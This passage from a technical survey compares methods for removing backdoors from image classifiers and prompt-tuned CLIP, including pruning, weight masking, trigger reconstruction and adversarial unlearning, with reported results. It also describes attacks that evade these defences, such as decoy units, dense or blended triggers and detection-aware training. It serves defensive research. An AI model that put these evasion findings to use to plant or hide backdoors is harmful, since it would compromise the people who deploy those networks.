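Using more steps to search for the worst disturbance does not always improve removal. With ε = 0.4 and one search step, ANP removed 233 units from a network with a Blended backdoor and left an ASR of 0.46%. With ten steps it removed 296 units, but the ASR was 31.34%. Wu and Wang suggest that under a large disturbance too many ordinary units become sensitive, and the backdoor units no longer stand out. With ε = 0.1, ten steps worked better than one, leaving an ASR of 0.90% instead of 65.19%. Clean accuracy was between 92% and 95% in all four cases, so measuring it would not have revealed the failures.

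### A bound computed from the weights: CLP

Channel Lipschitzness based pruning (CLP), from Zheng and colleagues, needs no images at all. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If *L*ₖ is the constant for the function from the image to unit *k*, then for any image:

‖*a*ₖ(*T*(*x*)) − *a*ₖ(*x*)‖ ≤ *L*ₖ · ‖*T*(*x*) − *x*‖

Averaging both sides shows that a unit's TAC cannot exceed *L*ₖ times the average size of the change the trigger makes to an image. A small trigger can therefore cause a large change only in a unit with a large *L*ₖ. But a unit with a large *L*ₖ does not necessarily respond strongly to the trigger, because it may be very sensitive to some other pattern.

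The exact constant is hard to compute, but each layer can stretch its input by at most σ(*W*), the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and the usual activation function, ReLU, stretches nothing. Multiplying the layers together gives an upper bound for unit *k* in layer *l*:

*L*ₖ ≤ ‖*w*ₖ‖ · σ(*W* of layer *l* − 1) · … · σ(*W* of layer 1)

Here *w*ₖ is the unit's row of weights. All units in a layer share the other factors, so comparing units within a layer requires only their own weights. For a convolutional channel, Zheng and colleagues reshape the weights into a matrix and use its largest singular value. The score is then an approximation and no longer a strict bound, but it correlated strongly with TAC in their BadNets network.

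CLP removes a channel if its score exceeds the layer's mean by more than *u* standard deviations. The scores in the ten-unit example have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so *u* = 2 gives a threshold of 2.9 and removes only unit A. With *u* = 3, CLP would remove nothing from any ten-unit layer, because one value out of ten can never be more than three standard deviations above the mean, but real layers usually have far more channels.

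With *u* = 3 on CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the average ASR of seven backdoors from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 points. It took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. With *u* = 5 on Tiny ImageNet, the ASR fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and accuracy fell by 1.04 points. The best *u* depended on the architecture and was about 9 for VGG-16. As *u* approached zero, CLP removed almost every channel, and for some attacks the ASR rose back to 100%, as it can in the last row of the example.

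### Behaviour after forgetting clean images: RNP and TSBD

Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), from Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, first damages the network on purpose:

1. Train all the weights to *increase* the loss on clean images, until accuracy is close to random guessing.
2. Freeze the damaged weights. Give each filter (the weights of one convolutional channel) a mask value between 0 and 1, starting at 1, and train only these values to reduce the loss on the same images.
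3. Return to the original network and remove the filters whose mask values ended below a threshold.

Because the images in step 1 are clean, the network mostly forgets ordinary features and keeps the backdoor. In step 2, training can scale whole filters but cannot restore individual weights. According to Li and colleagues, the network must then reuse backdoor filters to make up for the lost features, which lowers the mask values of those filters. It is not obvious why reuse would have this effect. A simpler explanation is that the surviving backdoor filters push clean images towards the target class in the damaged network, so shrinking them reduces the loss.

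The experiments show that both steps matter. Skipping the forgetting step left the ASR high, and restoring individual weights instead of scaling filters hardly affected the backdoor features.

With 500 clean images, RNP reduced the average ASR of 12 CIFAR-10 backdoors from 96.34% to 5.03%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.54% to 92.18%. ANP reduced the average ASR to 14.25% in the same tests. For BadNets, RNP removed 41 units and ANP removed 94. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, RNP reduced the ASR from 93.89% to 8.87% and accuracy by about three percentage points.

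More clean data sometimes made RNP much worse. With 5,000 images instead of 500, clean accuracy fell below 30% on networks with Input-Aware and label-consistent backdoors. Li and colleagues also report that RNP has difficulty with poisoning rates of 1% or less and with small architectures such as EfficientNet.

TSBD (two-stage backdoor defense), published in 2024, also makes the network forget clean images, but scores each unit by how much its weights changed in the process. As Iwahana and colleagues ran it, TSBD selects the 15% of units that changed most and zeroes the 70% of their weights that changed most. This removes many weights but few complete units, and fine-tuning on clean images then restores the network's accuracy.

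Li and colleagues, who proposed RNP, argue that forgetting leaves the backdoor largely intact, whereas TSBD treats the units that forgetting changes most as likely to carry the backdoor. Both could be right, since a unit's weights can change a lot while the unit still responds to the trigger. But the two methods may select different units.

### A 2025 comparison

Iwahana and colleagues ran all five methods against the same six backdoors (BadNets, Trojan, Blended, WaNet, Input-Aware and LIRA, which learns an invisible trigger). The poisoning rate was 10% and the clean set was 5% of the training set. The table gives averages over the six attacks, with clean accuracy first and ASR second.

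| Repair | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.73% / 99.71% | 92.20% / 99.54% | 94.23% / 98.95% |
| Fine-Pruning | 93.48% / 19.57% | 91.39% / 13.63% | 94.83% / 65.36% |
| ANP | 89.88% / 49.34% | 33.81% / 24.96% | 84.20% / 59.39% |
| CLP | 75.73% / 29.33% | 50.41% / 9.77% | 80.75% / 51.96% |
| RNP | 93.56% / 62.65% | 57.60% / 41.03% | 87.60% / 14.45% |
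| TSBD | 79.76% / 47.38% | 81.25% / 27.49% | 93.18% / 74.99% |

Iwahana and colleagues got far worse results than the original papers. For the Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10, they measured ASRs of 91.12% with ANP, 30.46% with CLP and 89.07% with RNP. The papers that introduced these methods report 0.46%, 1.90% and 0.33%.

Part of the gap probably comes from the settings. Iwahana and colleagues used one setting per data set for each method, while Li and colleagues set RNP's threshold separately for each network. Iwahana and colleagues also ran TSBD with ordinary fine-tuning, because TSBD's own version reduced accuracy too much in their tests. They had less reason to tune these methods because they were comparing them with their own. But an owner who doesn't know the attack couldn't tune the settings to it, so the 2025 figures may be closer to what an owner would get.

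Averages also hide results that were nearly all or nothing. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Fine-Pruning left an ASR of at most 2.11% for four backdoors, but 13.96% for Blended and 100% for BadNets. After CLP, the WaNet network had 10.23% clean accuracy and an ASR of 100%, so it gave the target class for practically every image.

On Tiny ImageNet, CLP reduced average ASR to 1.84%, but clean accuracy fell from 62.16% to 52.56%. Iwahana and colleagues set *u* to 3 on this dataset instead of 5, the value Zheng and colleagues used, so CLP removed more channels.

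Iwahana and colleagues also checked how many of the highest-TAC units among the final layer's inputs each method found. RNP did comparatively well on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and badly on Tiny ImageNet. Yet it left an average ASR of 62.65% on CIFAR-10 and only 11.24% on Tiny ImageNet, so a good ranking is evidently not enough to remove the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, RNP may have ranked the right units first and then removed too few of them, since its repair lowered clean accuracy by only 0.17 points, compared with more than eight points on Tiny ImageNet.

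All the networks in these experiments are convolutional. Anyone repairing a vision transformer would first have to decide what counts as a unit, since its main blocks have no convolutional channels for CLP or RNP to remove. Most transformers also lack the batch normalisation parameters that ANP masks.

### When backdoor and ordinary features share units

Pruning works cleanly only if the backdoor uses different units from those that classify clean images. Liu and colleagues' decoy attack shows that an attacker can prevent this separation. In their traffic-sign and speech networks, the attack made both clean and triggered inputs activate only 3% to 15% of the units in the last convolutional layer. They also point out that a backdoor can work without units of its own, by suppressing units that clean images activate or by making a shared unit respond more strongly than usual.

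A backdoor can also share units with normal classification when there are no decoys. Li and colleagues tested a feature-collision attack, which makes the backdoor's features coincide with ordinary ones. ANP removed 199 units and reduced clean accuracy from 94.67% to 81.97%, but the ASR was still 74.75%. RNP did much better, with an ASR of 1.80% and an accuracy of 90.93%, so a scoring method can still work when features are shared. Shared units may also explain the 52-point loss in one CIFAR-100 class after ANP, described earlier.

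Researchers have responded in several ways. One is to weaken individual weights instead of removing whole units. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, observe that removing a channel also discards whatever it contributes to ordinary classification, which matters most in small networks. Their method, AWM, gives every weight θ its own mask value between 0 and 1 and never rounds it to 0 or 1:

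minimise over *m*: α·*L*(*x*; *m*·θ) + β·max over Δ of *L*(*x* + Δ; *m*·θ) + γ·(sum of all mask values)

Here Δ stands in for the unknown trigger. It is a single pattern, limited in total size, that AWM adds to all the clean images to cause as many mistakes as possible. The last term pushes mask values down, so a weight avoids being reduced only if clean classification depends on it.

Chai and Chen tested the parts of their method separately on a small VGG network with an invisible-trigger backdoor, using only ten clean images, one per class. Clean accuracy was 86.22% before repair and 47.08% after ANP. Replacing ANP's unit masks with soft weight masks raised it to 70.82%, and the full method raised it to 80.32%.

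The attack success rates (ASRs) reported for AWM include triggered images from the target class, so a clean CIFAR-10 network would score about 10%. After AWM repaired a ShuffleNet with a Blended backdoor, the ASR was 2.69%, which means the network recognised at most about 27% of the triggered images that belonged to the target class. Either the overlay hid the objects or the repair damaged the network's ability to recognise that class. Overall clean accuracy also fell, from 84.37% to 69.75%.

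Fine-tuning after pruning, Liu and colleagues' own remedy, can restore lost accuracy, but it can also restore the backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues removed units according to an estimate of TAC, which the next section explains, and then fine-tuned the pruned networks on clean images:

| Data set and attack | ASR before repair | ASR after pruning | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, BadNets | 100.00% | 0.30% | 98.81% |
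| GTSRB, Trojan | 100.00% | 45.74% | 99.20% |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 97.07% | 69.98% | 47.00% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100.00% | 37.74% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10, LIRA | 99.98% | 87.60% | 26.02% |

For BadNets on GTSRB, pruning alone almost eliminated the backdoor, but fine-tuning on correctly labelled clean images brought it back. The remaining units presumably still held enough of the backdoor for small weight changes to restore it. Clean accuracy also rose from 94.51% to 95.08%, so an owner would have thought the fine-tuning had improved the model. For WaNet and LIRA, by contrast, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate further.

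Neural Polarizer inserts one new layer into the network and trains only that layer, using a few clean images, to filter the trigger's effect out of the activations. The repairer doesn't have to choose units to disable, so units that serve both the backdoor and normal classification can stay in place. Wu and colleagues group the method with pruning as a change to the network's structure, though it adds units to counteract the backdoor instead of removing the units that carry it. Because the original weights don't change, the backdoor is still in the network and would work again if someone removed the layer.

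## Repair by searching for the trigger or a stand-in for it

A repairer who had the trigger could train the network to ignore it. Later sections compare other repairs with this one. Without the trigger, the repairer can try to approximate this repair by searching for a pattern that, when added to clean images, makes the network assign many of them to one class, and then training the network to give the correct label when the pattern is present. A pattern found this way is called a reconstructed trigger.

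The search resembles ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pattern changes. At each step, the repairer computes how the loss depends on the pattern's pixels and adjusts them to make the chosen class more likely. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US research programme on backdoors, reports that a backdoored network's output often changes little when a triggered image is altered slightly. This should help the search, because a pattern close to the trigger will then also activate the backdoor.

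### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is based on the observation that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a clean network classify every image as "airplane" usually takes a large change to each image, but if the network has a backdoor triggered by a white square, changing nine pixels is enough.

They describe a candidate trigger by a mask *m* and a pattern Δ. The new colour of each pixel is:

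*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. The mask's size is the sum of its values. To test whether *t* is the target class, the search minimises over *m* and Δ:

(average over clean images of *L*(*f*(*x*′), *t*)) + λ·(size of the mask)

Here *L* is the cross-entropy loss. The first term pushes the images towards class *t*, and the second keeps the mask small. During the search, the repairer adjusts λ so that the pattern still sends more than 99% of the clean images to *t*.

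The repairer runs one search per class and looks for a class with an unusually small mask. The scan is slow when there are many classes. For a face classifier with 1,283 classes, each search took 14.6 seconds and the whole scan took 5.2 hours. Stopping most searches early reduced the total to 1.3 hours.

Suppose the searches on a ten-class network give masks of size 40, 92, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105 and 110. The outlier test then works as follows:

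1. Find the median size, which is 99.
2. Find each size's distance from the median: 59, 7, 4, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 11. The median of these distances is 4.
3. Multiply 4 by 1.4826 to get 5.9. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, this estimates their standard deviation.
4. Divide each distance by 5.9 to get the anomaly index of each class.

The class with a mask of 40 has an index of 59 ÷ 5.9, or about 10. That is above the threshold of 2, so the test flags the class as the target. The class at 110 has an index of 1.9, and the test ignores unusually large masks anyway. Medians help because one extreme value hardly changes them. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the class at 40 would be only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean, since its own small mask inflates the standard deviation.

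To retrain each network, Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training images, stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of them without changing the labels, and trained for one pass. They repeated this with the real trigger and with clean images only. The first four networks in the table have a backdoor triggered by a white square covering about 1% of the image. The last two are face classifiers with a backdoor from the Trojan attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular units.

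| Network | ASR before | After training with the reconstructed trigger | After training with the real trigger | After training on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube faces | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.00% | 95.10% |
| PubFig faces | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan, square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.00% | 10.91% |
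| Trojan, watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

On the four white-square networks, clean images alone left an ASR above 93%, so the drop in ASR clearly came from the reconstructed trigger. On the Trojan networks, clean images accounted for most of the drop. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 points, on GTSRB. The PubFig run used the full training set, which few owners of a downloaded network would have.

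Wang and colleagues also looked for attacks that would defeat their method. When nine white squares in different positions all triggered the same class, one run removed only one trigger, but three runs brought the attack success rate for all nine below 5%. When more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own trigger, small masks were no longer unusual, so the outlier test failed, although the searches still found the triggers. Source-specific attacks require a search for every pair of source and target class, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

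### Why a small mask misses other triggers

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, ran Neural Cleanse against seven CIFAR-10 backdoors, with a poisoning rate of 10% and a clean set of 5%. The table gives the ASR before and after repair. (I-BAU and SAU are described below.)

| Attack | No repair | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU | SAU |
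|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.79% | 2.01% | 4.48% | 1.30% |
| Trojan | 99.99% | 2.76% | 0.54% | 1.39% |
| Input-Aware | 99.30% | 0.70% | 0.02% | 1.26% |
| Blended | 99.76% | 99.76% | 26.83% | 5.20% |
| LF | 99.06% | 99.06% | 11.99% | 2.49% |
| SSBA | 97.07% | 97.07% | 2.89% | 2.16% |
| WaNet | 98.90% | 98.90% | 0.88% | 0.82% |
| Average | 98.26% | 57.18% | 6.80% | 2.09% |

Neural Cleanse left four of the seven rates unchanged to two decimal places. The outlier test almost certainly flagged no class on these networks, so the procedure ended without retraining. The average of 57.18% is misleading because each backdoor either nearly disappeared or kept the same rate.

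The Blended trigger shows why. Neural Cleanse's formula can represent it exactly, with a mask value of 0.2 at every pixel. But a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the mask's size is about 205, compared with 9 for the white square. In the worked example, the clean classes needed masks of about 100, so the test would not flag a mask of 205. The search might find a smaller pattern that also activates the backdoor, but the test would flag it only if its size were below about 87.

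Wang and colleagues saw the same effect with white squares on traffic signs. Larger squares produced larger reconstructed masks, and beyond 14×14 pixels the target class no longer stood out. The largest detectable trigger was bigger on networks with more classes, covering 39% of the image on the 1,283-class face network and 18% on the ten-class digit network.

WaNet and SSBA don't fit the formula, because they change each image differently and no fixed pattern can reproduce those changes.

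In Wei and colleagues' tests, plain fine-tuning did about as well as Neural Cleanse against BadNets and Input-Aware, so the reconstructed trigger may have contributed little even where the repair succeeded. Fine-tuning also weakened WaNet considerably, while Neural Cleanse took no action and left that backdoor fully working.

Neural Cleanse can also fail by damaging the network. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) tested it on harder images, where the backdoored networks had about 45% clean accuracy. Neural Cleanse reduced the average ASR of six backdoors from 96.94% to 0.54%, but average clean accuracy fell to 20.1%. For BadNets, clean accuracy fell from 45.4% to 5.05%, yet the repair still has a defence effectiveness rate of 0.80, well above the 0.5 for a procedure that does nothing.

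### Searches with weaker assumptions

One way to find more kinds of trigger is to search in a different representation of the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, add a transformation φ, which converts the image into another form, such as its frequencies, and an inverse ψ, which converts it back:

*x*′ = ψ((1 − *m*)·φ(*x*) + *m*·Δ)

If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is Neural Cleanse's formula. UNICORN searches for the mask, the pattern and the transformation together. This search could also turn a cat into an ordinary airplane, which would not be evidence of a backdoor. UNICORN therefore separates the network's internal activations into benign and compromised ones, and requires the reconstructed trigger to work through the compromised ones.

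According to the TrojAI final report, UNICORN's reconstructed triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.60% on backdoored networks, in tests with nine architectures and eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This rate does not measure whether the reconstructed triggers resemble the attacker's trigger or whether retraining on them removes the backdoor.

BTI-DBF, published in 2024, starts inside the network instead. Let *g*(*x*) be the features at some layer and *h* the rest of the network. As *BAN* (2024) describes it, the repairer first looks for a mask *m* over the features that minimises:

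*L*(*h*(*m*·*g*(*x*)), *y*) − *L*(*h*((1 − *m*)·*g*(*x*)), *y*)

The features that the mask keeps should be enough to predict the true class *y*, and the remaining features should lead to wrong answers. The repairer treats the kept features as benign and the rest as belonging to the backdoor. The repairer then trains a generator, a network that alters images so that the benign features stay nearly the same and the backdoor features change as much as possible. The method doesn't require the trigger to be a small patch or a fixed pattern, and it doesn't need a separate search for each class.

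*BAN* points out that nothing in the first step limits the size of the mask, so the mask can fill up with ones and leave no features in the backdoor group. Constraining the mask fixed this in *BAN*'s tests.

The two groups of features also have to be separable. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) applied the same kind of split to several attacks. For WaNet and Input-Aware, the backdoor features produced a much higher loss than the benign ones. For Narcissus and Adaptive-Blend, the difference was smaller, and defences generally had more trouble with these attacks. WaNet is therefore fairly easy for a method that works on features, although it is hard for Neural Cleanse because of how it changes pixels.

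A dense trigger can defeat BTI-DBF. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a clean-label attack that spreads a faint checkerboard over the whole image. The repairer had a 5% clean set from CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The network's predictions on images from BTI-DBF's generator were spread almost evenly over all classes, so the generator had not found the backdoor. The paper suggests that the trigger overlaps too much with the image's ordinary content for the method to separate them.

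Path-Aware Minimization, a repair covered in a later section, also relies on a reconstructed trigger, so the quality of the search affects it too.

### Training against the most harmful pattern

The repairer can also skip the search for a target class and train against whichever pattern does the most damage. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) introduced I-BAU, which solves:

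minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ *C* of (1/*n*)·Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + δ; θ), *y*ᵢ)

The inner search finds a single pattern δ of limited size that causes as much error as possible when added to all *n* clean images. The outer step changes the weights θ so that the network labels the images correctly even with the pattern added. The two steps alternate, so each new pattern is found using the updated weights and exposes the weaknesses that remain. The pattern can push images into any wrong class, so the repairer doesn't need to know the attacker's target class. AWM, described in the previous section, uses the same kind of stand-in to set its weight masks.

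The "implicit hypergradient" in the title deals with a complication in the outer step. The most harmful pattern depends on the weights, so changing the weights also changes the pattern. Writing *H*(δ, θ) for the average loss and δ*(θ) for the pattern, the full gradient is:

∂*H*/∂θ + (dδ*/dθ)ᵀ · ∂*H*/∂δ

Ordinary adversarial training treats the pattern as fixed and uses only the first term. The second term would be zero if the search reached an exact maximum inside the size limit, because ∂*H*/∂δ is zero there. In practice the search stops early, so I-BAU also estimates the second term.

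I-BAU worked against all eleven attacks in the original tests, with as few as 100 clean images, and took an average of 7.35 seconds for a standard backdoor with one trigger and one target. In the 2024 CIFAR-10 test, it did much better than Neural Cleanse but left the Blended attack with an ASR of 26.83%, possibly because no single δ can exactly match the change that blending makes. Blending changes an image *x* by 0.2·(*k* − *x*), where *k* is the overlay, so the change differs from image to image. On ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy collapses after I-BAU, as a later section describes.

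SAU, from *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, keeps a frozen copy of the original backdoored network. For each image, it searches for a separate small change that makes both the copy and the network under repair give the same wrong answer. The changed image is called a shared adversarial example. SAU then trains the network under repair to classify this image correctly, or at least to stop giving the same answer as the backdoored copy.

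The comparison is useful because any triggered image that still works after the repair is a shared adversarial example, meaning that both networks assign it to the target class. Eliminating all such examples within the size limit would therefore stop every trigger within that limit from working. In practice, the search finds only some of these examples, and a strong trigger may exceed the limit.

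In the 2024 test, SAU reduced the ASR to 2.09% on average and never left it above 5.20%. In Iwahana and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, SAU reduced the average ASR from 99.71% to 1.14%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 93.73% to 89.96%. Training a network to resist small changes in general, and not only the trigger, tends to reduce its accuracy on ordinary images.

A network can also have a low ASR after SAU and still misclassify triggered images. In the tests on harder images, SAU reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor from 99.98% to zero and left clean accuracy at 39.95%, but the network classified only 6.27% of triggered images correctly (its robust accuracy).

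### Reconstructing the trigger's effect inside the network

All these methods search for a change to the image. In November 2025, Iwahana and colleagues proposed searching instead for the change that the trigger causes in the features just before the final layer. They used the resulting estimate of trigger-activated change in the pruning experiment described in the previous section.

Let *h*(*x*) be an image's features and *w*ₖ the final layer's weights for class *k*. For each class, the repairer finds the smallest vector *s* that satisfies:

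(*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ)·(*h*(*x*) + *s*) ≥ 0, for every clean image *x* and every other class *j*

Ignoring the final layer's bias terms, adding *s* to the features therefore makes class *k* score at least as high as every other class on every clean image. A larger set of clean images doesn't make the problem harder, because for each class *j* only the image furthest from satisfying the condition matters. With 2,500 images and ten classes, this reduces 22,500 conditions to nine.

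The problem is a convex quadratic programme, so a standard solver finds the best solution. A solution is guaranteed to exist if the number of features exceeds the number of other classes and the differences between the classes' weights are linearly independent. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, which is enough for Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes but not enough to guarantee a solution for ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes, though one might still exist.

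The target class should need the shortest vector, because training the backdoor moves that class's boundary closer to the clean images. Iwahana and colleagues standardise the lengths using their mean and standard deviation, then flag a class that falls below a threshold:

| Data set | Lowest value, clean network | Lowest values, six backdoored networks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −2.0 |
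| GTSRB | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −2.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −3.5 |

The class with the lowest value was the true target in all 18 backdoored networks. But the right threshold depends on the data set. A threshold of −2.0 would flag a class in the clean Tiny ImageNet network, while −3.5 could never flag anything on CIFAR-10, because no value out of ten can be that extreme. An owner with a different data set would need some clean networks to choose a threshold.

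The repairer removes the backdoor by fine-tuning on two losses. The first is the usual loss on clean images. The second, weighted by β, is the loss against the correct labels when *s* for the target class is added to the features. The table gives average clean accuracy, then ASR, for the same six attacks as the pruning comparison.

| Repair | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 |
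|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.73% / 99.71% | 92.20% / 99.54% | 94.23% / 98.95% |
| FT-SAM | 92.86% / 2.02% | 90.25% / 6.46% | 94.57% / 34.09% |
| SAU | 89.96% / 1.14% | 88.15% / 2.59% | 92.85% / 0.09% |
| Reconstructed feature change | 92.24% / 2.43% | 89.40% / 1.73% | 93.94% / 2.39% |

The method kept more clean accuracy than SAU in all three settings and removed more of the backdoor than FT-SAM in two. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced the ASR to 0.41%, while clean accuracy fell from 62.16% to 58.88%. Its weakest result on CIFAR-10 was against BadNets, which uses the simplest trigger, with an ASR of 10.88%.

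Knowing the target class mattered more for accuracy than for removal. When Iwahana and colleagues skipped identifying it and used the vector of a random class at each training step, the average ASR was still below 5% on all three data sets, but clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell by another five points. The version that identifies the target class assumes there is only one, and they leave attacks with several targets for future work.

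### Finding the target class with a small adapter

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) separates the search for the target class from the search for the trigger. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It freezes a layer's weights *W* and learns an update Δ*W* = *B*·*A*, where *A* and *B* are narrow matrices with few entries.

The repairer trains one adapter for each class, using clean images of that class. Arazzi and Nocera expect the target class to need only a small update, in a direction similar to the existing weights, because the network already has a shortcut to that class. They measure:

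energy = ‖Δ*W*‖ ÷ ‖*W*‖

alignment = cosine of the angle between Δ*W* and *W*

The method standardises alignment and energy across classes, subtracts energy from alignment, and flags the class with the highest result as suspect. This difference picked the right class in 86.7% of cases, compared with 73.3% for energy alone, 67.2% for alignment alone and 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. The tests covered four data sets, four architectures and the BadNets, Blended and WaNet attacks.

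As a check, the method trains a second adapter for each class on images synthesised from the network. The two sets of adapters indicated the same class for 69.7% of the backdoored networks, and that class was correct in 98.4% of those cases. When the results differ, the method repairs a small group of classes instead of one.

These results are for a poisoning rate of 20%, which is much higher than most attackers would need. On CIFAR-10 at 1%, the selected group held about three of the ten classes on average and contained the true target only 42% of the time. Picking three classes at random would include the target about 30% of the time.

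To repair the network, Arazzi and Nocera search for a mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse does, but only for the suspected class. If the mask is compact, they train an adapter to give the correct labels when the pattern is present. If it covers much of the image, they assume the search has failed and fine-tune on clean images. The average ASR was 19.9% and the median 9.7%, so some repairs failed badly. Clean accuracy averaged 78.2%. I-BAU left a lower average ASR, 8.3%, but its clean accuracy averaged 54.6%. These figures cover only networks whose target class the method had identified correctly.

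When there are several candidate classes, the method repairs each in turn and keeps the repair that makes the attack fail. This step seems to need information an owner would not have, because measuring the drop in ASR requires the real trigger. In a test with the Narcissus attack, repairing the true target lowered the ASR by 54 points, while repairing the other three candidates did not lower it.

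### Prompt-tuned CLIP

The model CLIP classifies an image by measuring how well the image matches a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a new task by training a small network that adjusts these phrases for each image, while the large image and text encoders stay frozen. An attacker who does the tuning can put the backdoor in the small network, so inspecting the encoders would not find it.

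Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, search for a faint pattern δ that covers the whole image. With *s*ₖ for the score of class *k*, the search for candidate class *c* maximises:

average over images of [*s*꜀(*x* + δ) − (highest score of any other class on *x* + δ)]

The search can change each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels. It has no penalty for covering many pixels, which suits the faint, dense triggers that Neural Cleanse misses. It uses 1,000 unlabelled photographs of unrelated objects and only 32 steps per class.

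Including the strongest competitor in the formula makes the reconstructed triggers more effective. On networks with a backdoor from BadCLIP, an attack made for prompt tuning, they had an attack success rate (ASR) of 91.09%, compared with 77.66% for triggers reconstructed by raising the candidate class's score alone.

Jindal and colleagues score each class by combining the pattern's success rate with how easily the search found it, and flag a network if one class scores more than two standard deviations above the average. They tested 50 networks, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten data sets, and correctly identified 47 as clean or backdoored. The search covered up to 50 classes per network and always included the target class. An owner whose network has more classes, and who has no suspicion about the target, would have to search them all.

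CLIP-Inspector was also tested against an attacker who knows about the search and trains the network to respond only to the exact trigger. This training lowered the success rate of the reconstructed triggers by about 20%, but CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors. It also lowered the attack's own success rate by 30% to 40%.

To repair a network, they fine-tuned it on labelled clean images with the reconstructed trigger added. Across five attacks, including the one designed to avoid detection, average ASR fell from 84.37% to 6.10%, and clean accuracy changed from 80.61% to 80.82%. They don't report results for fine-tuning on clean images alone, which achieved a lot on Neural Cleanse's Trojan networks, so it is unclear how much the reconstructed trigger contributed.

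### Whether the pattern must resemble the trigger

A reconstructed trigger can help remove a backdoor even if it looks quite different from the real one. On PubFig, Neural Cleanse's mask had a size of 171, compared with 576 for the real white square. Training with the reconstructed trigger reduced the attack success rate from 97.03% to 6.09%, while training on clean images alone reduced it only to 93.30%. The network had learned to respond to part of the square, so training against that part was nearly enough to remove the backdoor.

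A reconstructed trigger's effect on the network's internal units matters more than its appearance, and how much that effect matters depends on the repair method. Wang, Yao and colleagues also tried using the reconstructed trigger to choose which units to prune. On the square-trigger Trojan network, the reconstructed trigger's mask was about a tenth of the real trigger's size and in a different part of the image. In the units most involved in the backdoor, average activation was 2.14 on clean images, 8.10 with the reconstructed trigger and 17.11 with the real one. After they pruned 30% of the layer's units, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the real one still worked on 87.3%. Retraining with the reconstructed trigger reduced the real trigger's attack success rate to 3.70%, although retraining with clean images would have produced most of that drop.

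This result also matters to an owner checking a repair. The owner can measure how often the reconstructed trigger works after the repair, and a fall to 10.1% would look encouraging. On the traffic-sign network, the success rates of both triggers fell together as more units were pruned, but an owner without the real trigger cannot tell whether that has happened.

The recovered pattern's resemblance to the real trigger matters more if the defender plans to clean the images and leave the network unchanged. *REFINE* (2025) shows that BTI-DBF recovered the BadNets patch well enough to erase it from triggered images. For the Blended attack, the recovered pattern was very different from the real one, so the cleaning damaged the picture and left most of the trigger in place. If the defender retrains the network, a pattern of the wrong shape can still help if it activates the same units as the real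 trigger.

### Patterns that work without a backdoor

Normal training, without any attacker, also produces universal adversarial patterns, which push many different images into one class. A search can wrongly identify one of these patterns as a trigger.

A pattern found by search can change a network's predictions even when the network has no backdoor. Zhu and colleagues searched for a pattern that changed each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range and sent images to a chosen class. They added it to images that already carried an attack's trigger, though the trigger alone has little effect on a clean network. On clean CIFAR-10 networks with a ResNet-18 architecture, the combination sent 85.00% of images to the chosen class, compared with 53.33% on GTSRB and 39.76% on Tiny ImageNet. A pattern's high success rate is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. It is more useful to compare the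 pattern with those for other classes, or with patterns found the same way in a clean network.

If the search finds a natural pattern instead of the trigger, training the network against that pattern may leave the backdoor in place. In Jindal and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse correctly identified the target class in 4 of the 40 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 140 other classes, 19 of them in clean networks. CLIP-Inspector identified 37 targets and wrongly flagged three classes. Its mistakes were on data sets whose classes the network separated poorly, such as types of aircraft, so even a small change could move an image into another class.

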